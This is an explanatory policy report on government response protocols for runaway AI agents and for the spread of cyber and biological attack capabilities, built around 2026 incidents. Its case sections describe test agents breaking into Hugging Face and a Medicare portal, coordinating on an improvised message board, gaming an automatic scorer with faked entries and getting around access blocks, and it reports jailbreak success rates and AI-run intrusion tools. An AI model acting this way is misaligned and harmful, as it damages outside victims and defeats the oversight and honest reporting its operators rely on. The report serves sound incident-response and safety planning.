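# Government response protocols for uncontrolled AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to non-state groups

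## What are the two emergencies, and what does a response protocol consist of?

A response protocol for AI emergencies is a set of decisions that governments make in advance about what counts as an emergency and what officials may do about it. Discussion in 2026 has centered on two kinds of emergency. In the first, an AI system that works largely on its own acts outside the control of the people who run it. In the second, AI gives criminals, terrorists or a single person the means to carry out a cyber or biological attack that once required the resources of a government.

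The two emergencies entered US-China talks at different times. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol with China to keep AI models from non-state actors (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent added "uncontrollable agents" to the dangers under discussion (wire report, *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* listed both cyber and biological weapons among the subjects for shared protocols.

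### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an account. A system that reads, answers and deletes the mail in an inbox by itself is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to check and send is not. An agent can have access to a tool without being allowed to use all of its functions. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, in Eurasia Review, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

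"Loss of control" has a wide and a narrow meaning. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use it for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, uses it only for cases where nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test and keeps going until its developer shuts it off two days later, the incident arguably meets the RAND definition but falls well short of the narrower one.

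Experts disagree about whether the narrow kind will ever occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of it. That was before OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The wide meaning is more useful for planning, because once the narrow kind occurs, recovery is by definition ruinously expensive or impossible.

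A non-state group is anyone who does not act for a government, from a ransomware gang to a single person acting alone. The line between state and non-state actors is not always clear. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays from a US-Chinese expert dialogue, the Chinese contributor Qi Haotian points out that models, cloud services and skilled people move between the two.

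A state-level capability is the ability to carry out a kind of cyber or biological attack that, until recently, only well-resourced governments could. One example is the ability to attack a power company or large bank in a way that defenders struggle to stop and that destabilizes a whole country's energy supply or finances. Kyle Chan, who wrote the opening essay of the Brookings collection, thinks AI may now bring such capabilities within reach of small groups without expertise. "State-level" refers to the capability's power and the resources it once required, so the term applies even when no state supplied the capability.

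Diffusion is the spread of such a capability to people who did not have it, often without any government's involvement. A company may sell access to its model over the internet. A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025. A rival may also train a cheaper model to imitate the first one's answers, a process called distillation.

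Or the developer may publish the weights, creating an open-weight model such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek or the gpt-oss models from OpenAI. Researchers and small firms benefit a good deal from these, since they can study and adapt models they could not afford to train. Users can also remove the safeguards. Hosting sites can take a model down, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved.

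Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Those tools include search engines, textbooks and older models, and leaving them out of the comparison makes every new system look alarming. A skilled intruder who uses a model to tidy up his code gets little uplift, while someone who cannot program gets a great deal if the model gives him a working attack. An attack also requires more than uplift. Qi argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

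### How the two emergencies differ

An AI agent can get out of control without anyone intending harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws on US agencies' guidance to distinguish an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, from what the agencies now call a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, governments can use the usual measures against attackers, such as arrest or sanctions, only against the organization that ran the agent. Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and "not a bunch of agents".

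People can often stop an agent because it runs on particular computers, which somebody owns and pays for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks and electric power among the things an AI system needs to function at global scale, and all of these have operators that a government can contact. An agent that had copied itself onto machines whose owners didn't know about it would be much harder to deal with. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps of such copying, such as passing the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing, although the relevant skills were improving.

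A capability that has spread has human users, possibly very many. A government will not know who most of them are, and most will do nothing wrong with it. There is also no single machine to switch off. If people use the capability through a company's online service, the company can still close accounts and block requests, but once the model's weights are on private computers, nobody can recall them.

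Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, compares this with nuclear weapons, which governments kept from terrorists partly through strict controls on critical materials. The same approach does not work for AI models because they are cheap to use, sold commercially and easy to replicate. Michael O'Hanlon adds in the same collection that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier. That leaves authorities to restrict the other things an attacker needs and protect likely targets, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing the software that hospitals run on.

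The two emergencies also differ in how long they last. With luck, an agent incident ends within hours or days, but once a capability has spread, the danger persists and an attack could come at any time.

### Where they meet

The two emergencies may look exactly alike at first. If a hospital network goes down or a bank finds an intruder in its systems, the cause could be an AI agent that got out of a test environment in another country, a gang with an open-weight model, or a foreign intelligence service. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and who is responsible for it, takes time that governments may not have. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments with little information may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Chan worries that a non-state group could attack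 one country while making the attack appear to come from another.

The two emergencies sometimes also overlap in substance. A person may deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems should be free. An agent may also break into an outsider's network without anyone instructing it to, leaving the victim with an ordinary cyber incident to handle, however the developer classifies it.

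Neither emergency is likely to stay inside one country. The developer, the testers, the cloud provider and the user may all be in different countries, and a failure that one of them discovers may matter to the others. Gruetzemacher raises a harder problem, which a purely national plan can't solve well. If an AI system had entrenched itself worldwide, governments would have to either coordinate to stop it or act on one another's territory without permission.

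### Why prevention is not enough

Prevention means making an emergency less likely, such as by testing models before release and limiting what an agent can access. Response begins once prevention has failed. Gruetzemacher argues that the existing literature deals almost entirely with prevention, and treats response as a field that needs its own planning.

Even very good prevention probably won't make a response plan unnecessary, partly because AI agents run so often. If safeguards held in 99,999 of every 100,000 agent runs, to take a hypothetical figure, a company with a million runs a day would still see about ten failures daily. Most would be trivial, but a serious one would require a response plan. Testing is also less reassuring than it was, because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and may behave differently in real use. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety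 institute, accordingly bases its approach on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". The US government's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote in *AI Incident Management* (2026), likewise calls for planning to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail.

Diffusion poses a further difficulty because one country's preventive rules do not bind another country's companies. Malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage." A government with strict rules at home therefore still needs a plan for attacks carried out with models it had no control over.

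None of this proves that response plans will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature, but efforts to make societies resilient to AI-related harm as uneven and largely untested.

### The six questions

A protocol has to settle in advance questions that are hard to settle well during a crisis. A partial model already exists. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices help a company handle its own incident but leave open most of what governments would owe one another.

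1. What triggers the protocol? If the threshold is too low, officials get false alarms and soon learn to ignore them. If it is too high, they lose the hours in which an agent is easiest to stop. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

2. Who must tell whom, and how soon? NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from a formal report to a designated authority about a particular incident. An emergency needs the formal kind. Between governments it also needs an incident channel, an agreed line for warning one another, and Xiao suggests starting modestly with designated contact points in the relevant agencies.

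3. Who decides? Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while the power to manage a national crisis lies with the government. Speed makes this worse. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A protocol may therefore have to let an engineer or an automatic cut-off act first, with officials reviewing the decision afterwards.

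4. Which actions may they take? The range runs from suspending one agent's account to shutting down networks or electric power. Gruetzemacher reserves the most drastic measures for cases where the alternative is worse than near-certain catastrophe, since they would disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. Governments need to agree beforehand how much harm the remedy itself may do.

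5. How do they keep the evidence? The quickest way to stop an agent may be to wipe the machines it runs on, which also destroys the record of what it did. The US agencies advise operators to preserve model weights and the computing environments as far as an investigation requires. Poor evidence has a practical cost during the emergency too: Japan AISI warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to an excessive shutdown of whole systems. It also leaves a government with little to show a suspicious neighbor when it claims that an attack was an accident.

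6. When does the emergency end? Containment, which means stopping an agent from acting further or spreading, is only part of the job. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. The US agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart any agent. With a diffused capability there is no comparable moment, because the capability remains in circulation. Governments would have to choose a substitute, such as the date by which hospitals and power companies have fixed the flaws that the attackers used.

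## What have real incidents with autonomous AI agents shown?

During the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outsiders' computer systems without being told to. The known damage was modest. The cases are useful for planning because each one required people to notice the agent, work out whose it was and tell the victim, which they mostly did late. In the best-documented case, the July attack on Hugging Face, the victim noticed before the developer did.

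### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from the developer's other systems and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

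The sandboxes shared one internal service, from which agents could fetch software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been misusing this service since the spring. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

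They had two more chances to find out. On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the shared service, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic took the service down completely. This time responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC).

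Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes this to warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff's advice in June was understandable. Agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look like hacking, so any laboratory that runs such tests will find it difficult to judge when they are attacking the wrong target.

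### The breach, and who noticed it

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. It let outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine what the agents did. Their joint findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had started on the evening of July 8 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual filters.

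Much of the trouble started with exercises that were probably impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Unable to solve them, the agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without the attack.

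OpenAI's own report puts more weight on a search for solutions online. The purpose of an intrusion makes little difference to the victim, but an official deciding whether it is espionage would want to know it. In this case, even investigators who had the agents' written reasoning differed somewhat in what they emphasized.

Early on July 11, agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face. By about 16:00 they were running commands on its production servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access in several server clusters. They took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to hacking exercises, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

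At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't discussed running out of time. If so, the largest single reduction in the attack was an accident, or at least nobody has claimed responsibility for it. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

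Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own, through monitoring software that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards broken and an open-weight model, but apparently not the possibility that a leading American laboratory was running a test.

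Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. A government team that plans to use commercial models in an emergency should arrange unfiltered access beforehand.

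On July 17 OpenAI, as a concerned customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Agents were taking over these systems too. Some of them belonged to a different internal model and were using access material that the earlier agents had left behind. The agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

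OpenAI still did not know about its part in the Hugging Face breach. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this exchange was when OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed this to Hugging Face that day and to the public on July 21.

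Switching the models off took longer. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on July 29 they found one more version still in use. The company needed nine days after it understood the problem to find the last of its own models on its own machines.

OpenAI says, plausibly, that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But quicker alerts will only help if people act on them, and in June staff let the run continue after a monitoring tool had raised an alarm. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which addresses this problem more directly.

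The record of the agents' behavior is unusually reliable. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, although most of these seem to be missing a small part of what the agent did. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

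The record of OpenAI's response is weaker. The company set the dates the investigators could examine, and its safeguards and handling of the incident were outside their remit, so the account of what OpenAI knew and when comes largely from the company itself. METR had proposed a more ambitious approach, The Decoder reported, in which independent investigators would trace such behavior to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address them. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

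### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its records for similar behavior, and in August it found a case from June 18. One of its agents had been researching public spending on medicines when it visited a website where Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics. The site blocked its access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

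Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reported that the agent reached public and non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. The site held statistics on health spending rather than patients' records, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw personal data. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Investigators also looked at three other Australian sites and found that the agents' activity there was normal use of public information.

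There is no sign that anybody in Australia noticed the intrusion in June, or that anyone stopped the agent. It seems to have finished its work and moved on. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on September 10. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, passed the matter to the national cyber security center on September 15. Albanese announced the intrusion in New York on September 23 (September 24 in Australia).

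Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's delay. The complaint was fair, but his own government was not especially quick either. Services Australia took five days to tell the country's cyber specialists about an intrusion into a government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that messages that came out later showed delays and worries in Canberra too. The government set up a taskforce to examine whether its existing procedures suit incidents caused by AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation.

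This case did much less harm than the Hugging Face breach, but it is more worrying in one respect. It happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation in which the agent's task was to look up health statistics, not to hack anything, so the peculiarities of hacking tests cannot explain it.

### Anthropic's models and a British test

Anthropic, a rival developer, similarly disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

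Neither company's tests show how often agents behave this way. A July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, does include the total number of runs. The institute recorded 122 runs with internet access on and safeguards off, and agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of them. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

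Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is not the failure rate of the AI products that people use at work, most obviously because the institute had removed the safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured the effect of its own safeguards by repeating ExploitGym tests with the standing instructions and software setup of its products. In some comparisons, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are early and OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but even a much smaller effect would make the British figure useless as an estimate for products.

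The kind of task also matters. A model told to find and exploit weaknesses will find some where it isn't supposed to. Reasoning length probably matters too. OpenAI found that agents joined the message board more often when it let them reason for longer, and it let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. The sample of 122 runs is also small. Even if the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 14% could easily have produced ten cases.

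The British result still matters because it shows that the behavior isn't confined to one company's tests and is common enough under these conditions for a tester to see it in an afternoon of runs. Developers have to turn safeguards off to learn what their models can do, and anyone who runs powerful agents this way should expect unsanctioned actions and have staff ready to deal with them.

### How long it took

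The table shows the delays in the two cases with the fullest timelines. The figures in brackets count from the day the agents broke in.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | July 11 | June 18 |
| Victim noticed by itself | About July 13 (2 days) | No sign that it did |
| Authorities first heard of it | By July 16, with no suspect (5 days) | September 10 (84 days) |
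| Developer knew its agents were involved | July 20 (9 days) | August (6 to 11 weeks) |
| Developer told the victim | July 20 (9 days) | September 10 (84 days) |
| Public learned whose agents they were | July 21 (10 days) | September 24 in Australia (98 days) |

The Medicare delay has two parts. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Then, for between 10 and 40 days, it knew but had not told Australia. A law requiring developers to report incidents promptly would shorten only the second period. Shortening the first would require better monitoring by the developer or the website's owner.

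In the Hugging Face case, the second period was very short because OpenAI told the company the same day it found out. Nearly all the delay came from OpenAI not knowing, and it might have lasted much longer. The two companies made the connection because OpenAI's agents had left stolen credentials where its staff could find them, and because Hugging Face had published its notice and was willing to compare findings. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as companies often do after a breach, one of those clues would have been missing.

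These figures look worse given how fast the agents moved. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after first running a command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face shut them out six days before OpenAI received the alert that triggered its response. In both cases, the developer's containment measures came too late to help the victim.

### Test errors or early loss of control?

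These incidents can be read as testing accidents. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards and asked its models to hack, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. It describes the result as "an outlier scenario" caused by an unlikely combination of circumstances. Hugging Face, the victim, has been fairly forgiving. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

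The agents' reactions to losing access support this reading. One assumed that the errors it was getting came from an overloaded server and decided to wait. Another reported on the message board that its credentials no longer worked. Neither acted like a system fighting for control. The agents did work hard to disguise their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small faked entries. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

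The incident can also be read as an early case of loss of control. The agents' instructions allowed only one approach to each exercise. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as out of bounds but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found precedents for this behavior. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for prying into systems outside their task, and they did so more often as training went on. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the incident was "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one we will get.

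The Hugging Face breach clearly counts as loss of control in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, since OpenAI could still shut its models down. The two readings can therefore both be true. "Test error" is a reasonable explanation of why the agents misbehaved, but it does not adequately describe the following week, when hundreds of agents attacked another company without their developer knowing. Calling the incident contained also gives OpenAI too much credit, because the attack ended through an unexplained halt and the victim's own defenses.

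These cases are a limited guide to a worse emergency. No agent resisted every attempt to stop it, and there is no evidence that any survived outside its developer's systems. The agents ran programs on other people's machines, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the activity once it decided to.

The lack of resistance in July is weak evidence about how agents would behave if they expected to be shut down. Most of the attacking agents were shut down without warning, so they had no chance to resist, and nobody has shown what they would have done with notice. The investigators' remit also did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm in other circumstances.

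Schneier thinks the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company instead of OpenAI. For about a week in July, Hugging Face could not rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compares the breach with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

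## How far have state-level cyber and biological capabilities reached non-state groups?

OpenAI could eventually shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody can do that to a model that criminals run on their own computers. By December 2026 criminals were using AI to break into banks and steal personal data in bulk, but no documented criminal case had caused the kind of damage that once required a state. The evidence on biology is much thinner, consisting mainly of tests of what models know, developers' own judgments and one randomized laboratory trial, which found no clear effect.

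### Which routes can a government close?

A dangerous capability can reach a non-state group by four routes: ordinary access to a model that a company hosts, published weights, stolen weights and distillation.

Governments have the most influence over hosted models, whose developers can still refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried ten times would probably succeed at least once, although repeated attempts make an account more likely to be noticed. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

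Attackers can also use other people's accounts. In October and November, decoy systems that Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded AI agents searching for access keys to commercial models, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searches.

A government can also require approval before a hosted model is released to the public. China requires providers to register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The assessment mostly covers political values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability, so a model could pass it and still help someone hack a bank.

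The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A government can therefore keep non-state groups from getting those weights only by forbidding the release beforehand. A ban in one country would still leave other countries' models available. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian argues against broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back developing economies, and prefers to target specific high-risk uses. His concern is fair, but targeting specific uses is hard with published weights because the same file serves every use.

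Stealing a model is already illegal, and governments can make it harder, though not impossible, by setting security standards for developers. A stolen model would not necessarily spread widely. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would have good reason to keep it to itself.

Distillation is probably the hardest route to close because the copy is trained on the same answers that the developer sells. Developers can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts. The copy may lack some of the original's capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much weaker than leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. One possible reason is that nobody can train a copy on answers that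 the original model refused to give.

The routes can also combine. Whoever steals or distills a model can publish the result, which gives everyone access to it.

### What models can do to a simulated network

AISI tests models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

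In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

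With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. More impressively, the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because they have no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

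By December AISI had built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models had solved it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about three in four. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

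This test addresses some of the objections to the earlier ones. For instance, Zero Energy had automatic defensive software, although it still had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off an important Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results.

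AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was more cautious. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given how those networks are usually defended, but he does not think the test proves that they could evade a capable security team.

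Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. That class is presumably the closest to what the best government teams do, so there is reason to doubt that the leading models have fully caught up with those teams.

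*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organization Epoch AI, used about fifteen public benchmarks to check whether the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated, as some people suspect. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, so the jump was real. But most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, which is only one part of breaking into an organization.

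### How far behind are open-weight models?

The models with the best results are all closed, and their developers can keep safeguards on them. The capabilities of the leading open-weight models are more relevant for a non-state group that wants no supervision.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its main example was GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has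 so few ranges.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, used a collection of benchmarks and the newer GLM-5.3. Its estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is useful for planning only if it stays about the same. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump closed models made in April. The first evidence after that suggested they were having some trouble doing so. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. However, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive work.

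Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. His forecast only projects the lag forward, so the date could be too early. Governments should probably plan for it anyway, because preparing a year too soon is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late.

A model's price matters as well as its skill. AISI put the cost of a long run on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A gang could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. V4-Pro does not get as far into the simulated network, but many criminals can succeed if only some of their targets are badly defended.

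### Who has used AI in real attacks?

The best-known early case involved a state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese government. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The agent sometimes claimed to have found things that it hadn't.

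GTG-1002's operation does not show that criminals can do the same, since the group could presumably draw on a government's intelligence and trained staff. But the AI system it used was a commercial product that anyone could buy, including a criminal gang.

In 2026 similar methods became much more widely available through ARTEX, a free program that directs AI models to carry out the stages of an intrusion. Its developer published it in July, supposedly for authorized security testing. By August attackers were using it against organizations around the world, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they first targeted the organization. The FBI warns that people with minimal technical expertise can use the program to attack many targets at once.

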